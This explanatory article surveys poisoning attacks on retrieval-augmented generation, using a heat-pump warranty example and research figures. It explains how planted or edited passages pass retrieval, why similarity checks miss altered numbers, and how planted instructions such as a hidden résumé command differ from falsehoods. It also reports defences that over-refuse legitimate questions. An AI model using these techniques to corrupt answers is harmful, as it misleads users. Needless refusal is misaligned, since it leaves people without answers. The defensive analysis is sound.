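# Poisoned knowledge bases in retrieval-augmented generation: the main types of corrupted content and how they differ

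## How a RAG system uses its documents, and who can change them

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer from documents as well as from its training data. Because that data stops at a cutoff date, the model lacks recent facts, has little information about any one company's products, and sometimes produces fluent but false statements. To work around these limits, a RAG system searches a document store, called its knowledge base, for each question and passes what it finds to the model. Customer-support assistants, search engines and internal company helpdesks work this way.

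Because the system draws on these documents for its answers, anyone who can change them can change the answers. Security researchers call such deliberate changes knowledge poisoning or corpus poisoning. The corrupted text may be a false number, a quietly altered condition, an invented notice, or a set of statements that contradict each other. These types have quite different effects in experiments.

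### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, the units that the system will later search and retrieve. Passage length varies between systems. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, used passages of up to 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with an overlap of 50 tokens so that a sentence on a boundary keeps its context. Other systems use blocks of a hundred words. An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is stored in a database. Passages about similar things get similar embeddings.

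When a question arrives, the same kind of model embeds the question, and the retriever compares that embedding with the stored ones. It returns the k most similar passages, where k is a setting that the operator chooses, often five. The system then puts the question, the retrieved passages and a standing instruction into one prompt, and the language model writes an answer. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the two stages as follows:

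R(q, D) = Top-k of σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) over all Dᵢ in D

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Here q is the question, D the knowledge base, E the embedding model and σ a similarity measure such as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. F is the language model, P the instruction and y the answer. The measure σ captures how close a passage is in topic to the question, but not whether the passage is true. The system uses this closeness as a stand-in for reliability, which Giri and colleagues call the "Security-Reliability Gap".

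Suppose a manufacturer sells a heat pump with a 24-month warranty, and three documents in its unpoisoned knowledge base give that figure: a warranty page, a service manual and a customer FAQ. A customer asks the support assistant, "How long is the warranty on the heat pump?" With k set to five, the retriever returns the three passages that give the warranty period and two on related topics, such as product registration and annual maintenance. The three passages agree and the other two don't contradict them, so the model answers "24 months".

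### What a corrupted passage has to do

Suppose now that someone adds a page giving the warranty as 12 months. The page can change the answer only if it meets two conditions, which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) derived in *PoisonedRAG*, the study from which most later work starts. Under the retrieval condition, the retriever must return the planted text among the top k results for the target question, so the text's embedding has to be close to the question's. Under the generation condition, the text must cause the model to give the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues test this with the planted text as the model's only context, reasoning that a text that succeeds alone is more likely to prevail alongside other passages.

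In their comparison runs, texts that the retriever always returned but that asserted no false fact produced the attacker's answer for only 3% of questions. Texts that stated the false fact, with no effort to get them retrieved, filled about half of the retrieved places on one set of questions and succeeded 69% of the time. On another set, they filled 99% of the places and succeeded every time. So a false statement on the right topic can meet both conditions without technical refinement.

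The main experiment used Natural Questions, a standard collection of questions with a store of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. The researchers chose 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 supply a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question. The system retrieved five passages for each question, and Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers. PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. On two other collections, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, the figures were 99% and 91%. With a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions set. The paper's abstract reports 90%, the figure that later papers tend to repeat.

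Five planted texts among 2.7 million can be enough because the language model receives only five retrieved passages, and the planted texts can fill all five places. In this experiment they took about 96% of the retrieved places, so the model usually had no true passage on the point in question. The 97% figure therefore mostly measures how readily a model repeats a claim that no other retrieved passage contradicts.

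Later measurements fit that reading. When Zou and colleagues raised k to 50, so that planted texts made up only about a tenth of what the model read, success fell to 41%. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reran the attack with a different language model, GPT-4o-mini, and got 62% on Natural Questions, a gap they attributed to the change of model. When they then added texts containing the correct answers to the store in two steps, success dropped to 11% and then to 3%. The extra texts both pushed many planted ones out of the top five and gave the model true statements to weigh against those that remained. The high success rates were measured on the original store, where most questions brought up only one correct text.

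A smaller and more realistic store gave a lower rate as well. He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tested a system that answers questions about UK building rules from 850 passages and from a graph of entities and relations that software extracts from them. Five planted passages per question produced the attacker's value for 33 of 150 questions, or 22%. The system placed 20 passages in the prompt, so the planted ones could not crowd out the rest. Even a single planted passage reached the prompt every time, yet success grew as He planted more, which means that retrieval was not what held the attack back. (Some newer attacks do get by with one document, as *DenialRAG* (2026) notes.)

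### Who can write to the knowledge base

None of these attacks needs access to the language model. In the stricter of Zou and colleagues' two settings, the attacker cannot read the store, cannot query the model and knows nothing about the retriever. On Natural Questions, this attacker succeeded 97% of the time, the same rate as one who could read the retriever's parameters. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, sort attackers by what they know, from an outsider who only sees answers to an insider who can inspect both model and documents. For corrupted content, however, it is more useful to know who can add text to the store, which is often more people than the operator supposes.

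The first group who can change the documents is employees with edit rights. At the heat-pump company, this might be anyone who maintains the warranty page. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out that FAISS, a widely used retrieval library, does not track who owns a document or who may write to it, so permissions depend entirely on the system around it. If the knowledge base draws on a shared wiki, anyone who can edit the wiki can change the RAG system's answers.

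Someone who steals an employee's password has the same powers, and the change log will show the employee's name. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026), a study of tax and benefits information, treats the insider and the compromised source as a single adversary because both hold valid credentials and can put a valid signature on a forged figure. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) also allows that a malicious document can have impeccable provenance, meaning a sound record of where it came from and who changed it. That paper deals with stores that continuously take in new documents while the system answers questions, so a bad document can affect answers before a person has looked at it.

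Many knowledge bases are copied from other sources, so upstream suppliers can change them too, though these suppliers are easier to forget. *TriFleetRCA* (2026) describes a system that advises engineers on computer failures and draws on runbooks, the written procedures for handling them. Its attacker edits the wiki or repository that holds the original runbooks, without touching the machine that runs the model. The next synchronisation then copies the changes into the knowledge base. Similarly, if an outside firm writes the heat pump's service manual, that firm, or anyone who has broken into it, can change one of the three places where the warranty period appears.

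Finally, systems that index Wikipedia, news sites or forums accept text from members of the public whom the operator has never met. Zou and colleagues cite what they call a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. The heat-pump company would face this risk if its FAQ included answers from an open customer forum.

### Insertion and in-place edits

These people differ in whether they can change existing text. A forum contributor can usually only add text, while an employee can open the warranty page and overwrite the number.

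Most experiments study only the first kind of change, insertion. Tran and colleagues call the assumption "insert-only" access and regard it as realistic: the attacker can add documents but can neither read nor delete the existing ones. *InceptionRAG* (2026) rules out changes to existing documents too, and so does He. The standard definition has the assumption built into it. Arzanipour and colleagues write the corrupted knowledge base D′ as the original one plus a set of poisoned documents:

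D′ = D ∪ D_poi

Zhang and colleagues use the same union. Everything that was in D is still in D′, the true records included.

An in-place edit does not fit this formula, because it also takes something away. If d is the true document and d* its altered version, then

D′ = (D \ {d}) ∪ {d*}

The first bracket is the original knowledge base without d. This difference determines whether the system still has any chance of finding the truth.

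In the warranty example, if an attacker inserts one page that says 12 months, the store holds four statements of the warranty period, three of them true, and with k at five the model may well read all four. If the attacker edits the warranty page instead, the store holds three statements, two of them true. The correct figure of 24 months survives the edit only because the manual and the FAQ repeat it. If they had never mentioned the warranty period, the model could still read one true statement beside the false one after an insertion, but an edit would remove the correct figure from the knowledge base, and the model could not recover it however carefully it read the remaining documents.

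Edits have a second advantage for the attacker. An altered passage keeps the original's place in the retrieval ranking because nearly all of its words are the same, while an inserted text has to compete for a place in the top k. Patil argues that a passage from a government document with one changed figure still ranks high for the questions it used to answer, and that in a store of a thousand or more passages it is often the only one on its topic. A defence that relies on a majority vote among passages then has no others to compare it with.

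The boundary between inserting and editing is less clear in practice than in the formulas. Papers commonly give editing a Wikipedia page as an example of insertion, although an editor who can add a false sentence can usually delete the true one too. Some studies allow for both. Giri and colleagues assume an attacker who can "insert or modify" documents, and some of their tests swap names and numbers inside each question's source document. However, they measure whether a checking tool detects the change, not whether the language model repeats it. The success rates of 97%, 62% and 22% all come from insertion, and they are a poor guide to what an edit would do. An edit should be more dangerous than an insertion when a fact appears only once in the store, but if many documents repeat the fact, a single edit leaves plenty of true text to contradict the false version.

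### Attack success, refusals and clean accuracy

Judging a poisoning experiment requires three measures. The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions that the system answers as the attacker intended. The refusal rate is the share of questions it declines to answer. Clean accuracy is the share it answers correctly when nobody has corrupted the knowledge base. Most papers lead with the attack success rate and rarely give the refusal rate.

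The table gives invented results for three versions of the support assistant, each asked the same ten questions about the heat pump. The counts come from a corrupted store, with a false answer planted for each question. Clean accuracy comes from asking each version the same questions with the store intact.

| Version of the assistant | Attacker's answer | Correct answer | Declined | Attack success rate | Refusal rate | Clean accuracy |
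|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check on documents | 6 | 3 | 1 | 60% | 10% | 90% |
| Declines whenever in doubt | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0% | 80% | 30% |
| Removes the planted documents | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The second and third versions both have an attack success rate of zero, but one of them works and the other has almost stopped answering questions. The same problem appeared in He's tests, where every defence that included a check on the finished answer refused between 69% and 80% of the questions about poisoned content, and clean accuracy fell by up to 74 percentage points. He also found that none of the earlier papers under review had reported the share of questions refused, so their low attack success rates need to be interpreted with some care.

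Comparing rates between studies is harder still, because the scoring rules differ. Suppose the assistant replies, "The warranty is 24 months, although one notice gives 12." Zou and colleagues count an answer as a success for the attacker if it contains the attacker's answer anywhere, so this reply would count. He also requires that the correct value be absent, so it would not. The looser rule did not distort Zou and colleagues' results much. When they read the answers themselves, the rate moved from 97% to 98% for PaLM 2 and from 97% to 92% for GPT-4. Some attacks try to stop the assistant from answering rather than make it give a false answer. For those, Zhang and colleagues score "I don't know" as a success, so the attack success rate measures how often the assistant refuses to answer.

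Clean accuracy matters for interpreting attack figures as well as for judging defences. In Zou and colleagues' main experiment, the system answered 70 of 100 questions correctly before any attack. The attack then produced the planted answer for 97 questions. At least 67 of those planted answers replaced a correct answer, and up to 30 replaced one that was already wrong or missing.

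## Four types of corrupted content and how to tell them apart

Most of the experiments described so far planted a false answer to a question that the system was about to receive. An attacker has other options. They can keep the figure of 24 months and change the date from which the period runs, or leave the warranty page alone and publish a separate notice that takes the cover away. Three questions help to tell such changes apart:

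1. Which part of the record is false?
2. Is the true statement still in the knowledge base?
3. Does the attacker want a wrong answer, or no usable answer?

In computer security, an attack that makes a system give wrong answers violates its integrity, and an attack that stops it from giving usable answers violates its availability.

There are four main types of corrupted content. A direct value change replaces the number, date, name or other value that a question asks for. A subtle factual edit keeps that value but changes the wording that determines how it applies, such as a condition, scope, qualifier or negation. Misleading context leaves the true records intact but surrounds them with false material that changes what a reader concludes from them. A contradiction-based availability attack plants conflicting statements so that the system refuses to answer, hedges or becomes unreliable.

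| Type | Corrupted text | What is false | Is the true statement still there? | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct value change | "24 months" becomes "12 months" | The figure | Yes after an insertion; not on that page after an in-place edit | Wrong answer |
| Subtle factual edit | "24 months from delivery" becomes "24 months from manufacture" | The start date | Yes after an insertion; not on that page after an in-place edit | Wrong answer |
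| Misleading context | An invented notice voids the cover unless a dealer services the pump every year | The notice | Yes, word for word | Wrong answer |
| Contradiction-based availability attack | Three pages state 12, 24 and 36 months | Two of the three figures | Yes, on one page | No usable answer |

The "edit" in "subtle factual edit" refers to the change in wording, so the term also covers an altered copy inserted into the store. In the contradiction example, the attacker has changed the manual and the FAQ, so only the warranty page still gives 24 months.

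Suppose a pump leaves the factory in January 2026 and reaches its owner in July 2026, and its cover correctly runs until July 2028. The direct value change moves the end date to July 2027. The subtle factual edit moves it to January 2028, but the assistant can still answer "24 months", and a test that checks only for that figure would mark the answer as correct. The invented notice leaves the end date unchanged but states that an owner who used an independent engineer has no cover. With the contradiction, the assistant may give the owner no date or three different dates.

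### Hard cases

The type of a corrupted sentence depends on the question the customer asks. If the customer asks "How long is the warranty?", the change from delivery to manufacture is a subtle factual edit. If the customer asks "When does the warranty start?", the same edit is a direct value change, because it alters the answer requested. This causes little trouble in practice because researchers choose their questions before an experiment, and operators usually know what customers ask.

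Changing a warranty from 24 months to 23 is a direct value change, however small, because the attacker has altered the figure the customer asked for. "Subtle" refers to which part of the record the attacker alters, not the size of the alteration. In the example above, the edit to the start date removes six months of the owner's cover, while the change to 23 removes one. The distinction also matters for checking, because software that compares the warranty figures on the page, in the manual and in the FAQ would detect 23 as easily as 12, but would miss the new start date unless it also compared the conditions.

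**A correct value from the wrong year.** Suppose the manufacturer gave 12 months until 2023 and has given 24 since. If an attacker writes 12 into the current page, that is a direct value change, even though 12 used to be correct. If they add the old page with a current date on it, that is a subtle factual edit, because the false date makes an old figure look current. The customer is told "12 months" in both cases. If the old page is in the store with its original date, it contains nothing false, and a model that answers "12 months" from it has misread the evidence.

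Perhaps nobody attacked anything in that last situation, and an employee forgot to delete the page. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* lists contradictions between data sources as a separate risk from data poisoning. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes a widely used list of security risks for language-model applications.) But under the same entry, poisoning can be unintentional, so the boundary between an outdated store and a poisoned one is not very firm. An investigator can't tell from the text alone whether the page is an attack or an oversight, and so needs its provenance.

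How a true but incomplete statement enters the knowledge base determines whether it belongs to one of the four types. Suppose the real terms grant 24 months of cover only to owners who register the pump. If someone with edit rights deletes the registration clause, that is a subtle factual edit, because a condition has gone even though every remaining word was in the original. If someone instead adds a page that mentions the 24 months but omits registration, and leaves the full terms in place, the page belongs to none of the four types. It isn't a subtle factual edit because no true record has changed, and it isn't misleading context because that requires false material. Widening the definition of misleading context to include this page would also include nearly every short summary in a normal knowledge base.

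**A contradiction can produce a wrong answer.** A model that retrieves 12, 24 and 36 months may decline to answer, list all three figures or pick one. If it picks 12, the customer gets the same false answer that a direct value change would have produced. The attack is still a contradiction when classified by content. The attacker's goal is harder to determine, because investigators can see the documents and answers but rarely learn the intent behind them.

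The number of false figures in the documents offers a clue. A single inserted page that gives 12 months contradicts the true pages but supports only one false figure, so it counts as a direct value change. An attacker who wanted the assistant to answer "12 months" would have little reason to plant 36 as well, because it would give the model another competing answer. The clue is weaker if the pages come from different people or if the 36 is an old typing error.

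### When content and effect disagree

That last case is an example of a wider problem. Sorting attacks by what the planted text contains produces different groups from sorting them by what the system does afterwards.

*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by the effect the attacker wants, which may be a chosen false answer, a biased opinion or a hallucination, meaning a fabricated answer. For hallucination, the attacker specifies an answer that the system should avoid rather than one that it should give. If the answer to avoid is "24 months", then 12, 18 and 60 months would all serve. Such an attack does not quite fit the integrity question, because the attacker has no particular wrong answer in mind, and it does not fit availability either, because the system does answer. A biased opinion fits the four types even less well, because a question such as "Is this heat pump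 a good buy?" has no entry in the record to falsify.

Zhang and colleagues, whose benchmark reran the *PoisonedRAG* attack, sort 13 attacks by the attacker's objective. Seven are targeted poisoning, three are denial of service and three are trigger-based denial of service, in which the system should refuse any question that contains a chosen word or phrase. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker tries to maximise one of these quantities:

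Targeted poisoning: (1/|Q|) Σ 1[yᵢ = aᵢ]

Denial of service: (1/|Q|) Σ 1[yᵢ = refusal]

Trigger-based denial of service: E(1[y = refusal]) over questions that contain the trigger

Q is the set of targeted questions, yᵢ is the system's answer to question i, and aᵢ is the answer the attacker chose for it. 1[...] equals one if the condition inside holds and zero otherwise, and E is an average over the questions users might ask.

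These quantities depend on the planted text only through the answer it produces. Direct value changes, subtle factual edits and misleading context therefore all count as targeted poisoning. A contradiction counts as denial of service if the assistant refuses to answer. But if the assistant replies, "The documents give 12, 24 or 36 months", that is neither a refusal nor the attacker's chosen answer. Under a strict reading of the formulas, the attack has then achieved nothing, even though the customer still doesn't know how long the warranty is.

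The opposite disagreement can also occur, when changing one detail leads to no answer. Suppose an employee edits the warranty page so that it names a different model of heat pump, and no other document gives the warranty period. By content, this is a subtle factual edit, because it changes which model the statement covers but keeps the warranty period the same. But when a customer asks about the original model, the assistant finds nothing that applies and may decline to answer.

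Classifying corrupted text by its content is more useful than classifying it by its effect for anyone inspecting a knowledge base, because they can read the text before any customer asks about it. Experiments measure the effect. A result is easiest to interpret when it is reported with both, for example "a direct value change, which produced a refusal".

### SafeRAG's four classes

*SafeRAG*, by Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025), is the benchmark whose classes come closest to a classification by content. They collected Chinese news articles in August and September 2024 and built 100 questions from them, each with eight true passages that together contain the answer. They then prepared four kinds of attack text, all of which degraded the RAG systems they tested. The class names are a little misleading when applied to the heat pump example.

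Silver noise is evidence that contains part of the answer. Liang and colleagues asked broad "what", "why" and "how" questions, whose answers have many parts. If many retrieved passages repeat one of those parts, the others may not reach the model. For the heat pump, someone might ask "What does the warranty cover?", and the planted pages might all mention the compressor but leave out the fan and the controls. The answer would then be incomplete even though every page is accurate. Like the added page that omits registration, silver noise falls outside the four types.

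Despite its name, most inter-context conflict is closer to a direct value change or a subtle factual edit than to a contradiction-based availability attack. Annotators altered true passages, with the smallest possible changes or with some rewriting, so that they conflicted with the true evidence. The annotators had to keep the details that tie a passage to its question, such as the year or month of an event, because otherwise the altered passage would concern something else and no longer conflict with anything.

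Inter-context conflict is conflict between retrieved passages, which researchers distinguish from conflict between a passage and what the model learned in training. A model that learned a country's capital in training can detect the error when a passage names the wrong city. It probably learned nothing about the warranty on one company's heat pump, so the only evidence against a false figure is in the other passages. Liang and colleagues consider inter-context conflict more hazardous for this reason. They expect conflicting texts to produce vague answers as well as incorrect ones, so this class covers attacks on both availability and integrity.

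A soft ad is promotional text inserted into a true passage, sometimes next to the name of a government body or other authority to lend it credibility. Liang and colleagues class it as implicit toxicity because it is malicious but looks professional and harmless. On the warranty page, it might be a sentence claiming that the manufacturer recommends one firm's paid service plan. If the recommendation is invented, the sentence is misleading context. But the attacker only needs the ad to appear in the answer, which can still give the correct warranty period, so soft ads don't fit well into the choice between a wrong answer and no answer. An accurate ad would again fall outside the four types.

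White denial-of-service text is disguised as a safety warning. It contains a claim that the retrieved evidence is badly distorted and an instruction to the model to refuse to answer. The aim is to make the system unavailable, which does not require any conflicting warranty figures. The claim counts as misleading context because it is a false statement about the other documents, which remain intact. The instruction to refuse is not a claim, and it fits none of the four types.

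### Falsehoods and instructions

A planted falsehood is a false statement, such as "The warranty lasts 12 months" when it doesn't. A planted instruction is a command to the model, such as to answer "12 months" whenever someone asks about the warranty, and is neither true nor false. Security researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for planting instructions in material that a model will read.

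The only data poisoning scenario in the LLM08 entry inadvertently illustrates the difference between an instruction and a planted falsehood. A job applicant hides text in a résumé telling the screening system to recommend the candidate, and the system does so. If the applicant had invented a university degree instead, that would have been a planted falsehood. A human recruiter could believe the degree too, but would be unlikely to follow instructions hidden in a résumé. An instruction works only because the model fails to separate the material it reads from the commands it should follow, whereas a falsehood can deceive any reader who trusts the document.

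*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists several measures against indirect prompt injection. Developers can filter instructions out of third-party data, mark untrusted text in the prompt, or train models to give such text less authority. A model that ignored every instruction in its retrieved passages would be safe from the résumé trick, but it would still repeat "12 months", because it is meant to repeat what the documents state.

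Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the two kinds of text also behave differently. They compared planted instructions with planted falsehoods from an attacker who could read the retriever's parameters. On the original Natural Questions store, the instructions succeeded for 97% of questions and the falsehoods for 64%. After correct texts were first added to the store, the rates fell to 14% and 15%. The planted instructions had become harder to retrieve. Zhang and colleagues measured this with a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many planted texts were retrieved with their share of the retrieved material. The instructions scored 0.26 and the falsehoods 0.53. So an instruction may still be more powerful once it reaches the model, but here it reached the model less often. These results are for two particular attacks, and better-written instructions or falsehoods could change the comparison.

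Some texts combine a false claim with an order. The white denial-of-service warning makes a false claim about the evidence and orders a refusal. An invented company notice might state that the old warranty terms have lapsed and that support staff must quote 12 months. If a filter removed only the order, the false claim could still mislead the model, and if it removed only the claim, the order would remain without a reason to support it.

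A planted instruction is meant to direct the system that reads it. A command alone is not evidence of planting, because genuine service manuals are full of them, such as "Clean the filter every three months." These are meant for the owner, and the assistant should pass them on. It is sometimes hard to judge whom an instruction is meant for, particularly when a notice is addressed to support staff and the assistant is doing their work.

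### How surveys and official lists classify the same acts

Two surveys from 2026 sort attacks by where they enter the system. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses four classes: poisoning of the knowledge base before retrieval, manipulation of the retrieval step, exploitation of the retrieved text, and extraction of private information. It also labels each attack by whether it targets integrity, availability or confidentiality, and by whether the attacker knows the questions in advance. All four types of corrupted content enter before retrieval, so they belong to the first class, along with 42 of the survey's 64 attack papers.

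Xu and colleagues separate planted instructions from knowledge poisoning in principle, but they classify each paper by where the attacker first acts, and an attacker who wants an instruction retrieved usually has to put it into the store first. So they class only one attack paper mainly as exploitation of retrieved text. They discuss five others under both classes, including two that induce refusals.

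*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by whether they target the database, the retriever or the language model. Among threats to the database, it lists data poisoning separately from "indirect attacks", which use outside documents to carry prompt injections. It describes data poisoning as making the system produce content that the attacker chose in advance. That description fits a false warranty period well, but not a set of contradictory figures.

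In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues instead place "knowledge base poisoning" under indirect prompt injection, as a technique for attacking integrity, and give *PoisonedRAG* as an example. They reason that generative models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so anyone who controls the data can influence the system. This fairly describes how the attack reaches the model, but it puts a page with one wrong number in the same category as a hidden command. A security team that relied on the label might look for commands and overlook the wrong number.

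OWASP's 2025 list covers content corruption in several entries. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers tampering with training and embedding data and describes poisoning as an integrity attack, though its scenario with falsified documents concerns training. The LLM08 entry is specific to RAG and lists insiders and unverified data providers among the sources of poisoned data. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* includes a scenario where an attacker modifies a document in a RAG repository.

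| Classification | Sorts by | False content meant to produce a wrong answer | Contradictions meant to prevent an answer | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Attacker's objective | Targeted poisoning | Denial of service, if the system refuses | Same classes as falsehoods |
| Xu and colleagues | Point of attack | Knowledge poisoning (integrity) | Knowledge poisoning (availability) | Exploitation of retrieved text, or knowledge poisoning if insertion comes first |
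| Mu and colleagues | Component under attack | Data poisoning | No clear place | Indirect attacks |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Route and security property | Indirect prompt injection (integrity) | No example | Indirect prompt injection |
| OWASP, 2025 list | Kind of weakness | Data and model poisoning; vector and embedding weaknesses | Conflicting sources appear as a risk, not as an attack | Prompt injection; vector and embedding weaknesses |

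OWASP replaced its list of LLM security risks in August 2026. The new list keeps prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and vector and embedding weaknesses as separate categories, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP (2026) also maps the list to other frameworks, including NIST's and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems.

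Contradictions fit the official lists least well. The availability examples that Vassilev and colleagues give for indirect prompt injection are all planted instructions to carry out a time-consuming task, stop using a tool or garble the output. The LLM08 entry mentions conflicting sources but does not present them as something an attacker might plant. An organisation that tested its support assistant against only these examples would try hidden commands but might never try three pages with three different warranty periods.

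## Direct value changes

A direct value change needs the least text of the four types. On the warranty page, "24 months" becomes "12 months" and nothing else changes. The false sentence is as clear and relevant as the true one, so the rest of the system is unlikely to treat it differently.

### From the document to the answer

Suppose an employee makes that change. The assistant works from stored passages, not the live website, so it keeps answering "24 months" until the software next indexes the page and gives the altered passage a new embedding. When a customer then asks how long the warranty lasts, the question contains no number for the retriever to check the 12 against. The retriever still returns the passage because it is about the heat pump's warranty, and the language model repeats the figure because the passage directly answers the question. If the assistant cites its sources, it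 links to the manufacturer's own warranty page.

The citation is accurate, which makes the error hard to notice. A customer who follows the link will find "12 months" on an official page, and software that checks whether the cited passage supports the answer will find that it does. *Cited but Unused* (2026) uses the same kind of change to test whether answers really come from the passages they cite. The researchers took a value that appeared in both an answer and its passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the model again. A model that dates the iPhone to 1967 because an edited passage does so counts as faithful to its source, although the answer is wrong.

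Tests by He on UK building rules included a checker of this kind. When nothing kept planted passages from reaching the model, 115 wrong answers passed the check, and 110 of them cited a planted passage. The checker also gave these answers higher confidence scores than correct ones (0.74 against 0.64 on average), because the planted passages supported them.

A model can still reject a changed value if it learned the true one in training. *ClashEval* (2024) tested five commercial models on questions they could answer correctly from memory, with a wrong value placed in the retrieved text. They gave the wrong value in 31% (Claude Opus) to 63% (GPT-3.5) of cases. These models are old, and their rates are weak evidence about current ones. More recent results come from much smaller models. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) tested attention-based models, the design behind most chat assistants.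 Those with at least 410 million parameters repeated a false fact from a 31-line text on at least 94.6% of questions.

The surrounding text also affects how likely a model is to give the false answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compares a bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborates the same claim. The passage made the false answer more likely in all 31 models tested, by 0.19 in the median model. A number changed on a real warranty page is also surrounded by fluent text, but that text describes the product and offers no support for the new figure.

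Some answers repeat the planted value and add that it looks wrong. In *Cited but Unused*, about four fifths of Qwen2.5-14B's objections of this kind concerned an ordinary year that only the model's own knowledge contradicted. Such objections help with the iPhone, but probably not with the heat pump's warranty. Patil gave TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, altered versions of eight facts about taxes and benefits, and it repeated the false figure every time. Eight questions and one small model are thin evidence, but the result is what one would expect when nothing in the prompt contradicts the false figure.

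Models don't seem to write much worse when they have reason to doubt their material, either. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), models wrote texts from structured data, some of it deliberately false. An AI judge rated the texts from false data only 0.05 points lower on a scale of 1 to 5. A second judge found a gap three to four times as large, which is still small.

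### Why the embedding hardly moves

Some defences look for corrupted passages by comparing embeddings. Their usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two embedding vectors number by number and adds the results, and the denominator multiplies the vectors' lengths. Embeddings that point the same way score 1, and those at right angles score 0.

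Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the warranty page had the embedding (3, 4). A page on maintenance might have (4, 3). Both embeddings have length 5, so their similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25, or 0.96. If the edited warranty page has the embedding (3.1, 4), its similarity to the original is 0.9999. A check that raised an alarm whenever the similarity fell below 0.95 would miss both this edit and the replacement of the whole page with the one on maintenance.

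Real embeddings are much longer: MiniLM, the smaller of Patil's two embedding models, produces 384 numbers per passage. He made 174 altered versions of 12 passages written in the style of US government documents, changing amounts by between $1 and $50,000. The mean similarity between original and altered passages was 0.9989 with MiniLM and 0.9979 with the other model, BGE. A check that flagged passages whose similarity had fallen by more than 0.05 or 0.08 would have caught none of the 174. A threshold of 0.02 would have caught one with MiniLM and three with BGE.

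The size of the change made almost no difference:

| Change in the amount | Altered pairs | Mean cosine similarity (MiniLM) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 54 | 0.9989 |
| 1–5% | 31 | 0.9983 |
| 5–10% | 15 | 0.9990 |
| 10–50% | 34 | 0.9990 |
| 50–100% | 14 | 0.9993 |
| Over 100% | 26 | 0.9989 |

In the most extreme case, Patil raised a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500, and the similarity was 0.9998. A change from $15,000 to $15,500 gave 0.9997. So keeping the error small does not help an attacker evade this kind of check.

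The 174 pairs are a narrow sample because they come from only twelve passages, so many share the same surrounding text. But Patil repeated the measurement on 100 pairs from real publications of the US tax authority and found a mean similarity of 0.9996, with a minimum of 0.9974.

These figures also explain why an edited page keeps its place in the retrieval ranking. If embeddings are scaled to length one, editing a passage can change its similarity to any question by no more than the distance between its old and new embeddings. When the similarity between those two embeddings is 0.9998, the distance is 0.02, so the edited page can swap places only with passages whose similarity to the question was already within 0.02 of its own.

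Embeddings contain some information about a number's size, so Patil's conclusion that embedding models encode "the presence of a number, not its value" is slightly too strong. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 embedding models on short phrases such as "5 meters", where the number makes up about half the text. The models got 68% of comparisons right, such as placing 2 metres closer to 2.5 metres than to 7 metres, against 50% by chance. MiniLM scored 70%, and a model from the BGE family scored 68%. The embeddings also reflect how a number is written. In two of the most downloaded models, 2.5 metres was closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, apparently because 2.5 and 7.5 both have a decimal point.

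Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 embedding models on a task closer to retrieval. They paired questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built on large language models did a little better than older ones, at 56% compared with 51%.

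Even perfect scores on these tests would not protect the warranty page, because the customer's question contains no number to compare with the 12. Better numeracy would help a check that compares passages with each other, such as the warranty page and the service manual.

Patil's measurements compare each altered passage with its own original. An operator who still has the original page could more simply compare the words and see the changed figure at once. The blind spot matters for defences that have access only to the current store and look for passages that stand out from the rest.

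### The proof and its assumption

Patil also offers a proof that embeddings must be insensitive to numbers. It assumes mean pooling, in which the model computes a list of numbers for each token and averages these lists to get the passage's embedding:

η(d) = (1/n) Σ hᵢ

Here d is the passage, n its number of tokens and hᵢ the representation of token i. Suppose the amount takes up t tokens, and changing it alters only those t representations, each by at most B. Then the embedding of the altered passage d′ satisfies

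‖η(d′) − η(d)‖ ≤ (t/n) · B

If the amount takes up two tokens of a 200-token passage, changing it can move the embedding by at most 1% of B. This limit shrinks as the passage gets longer.

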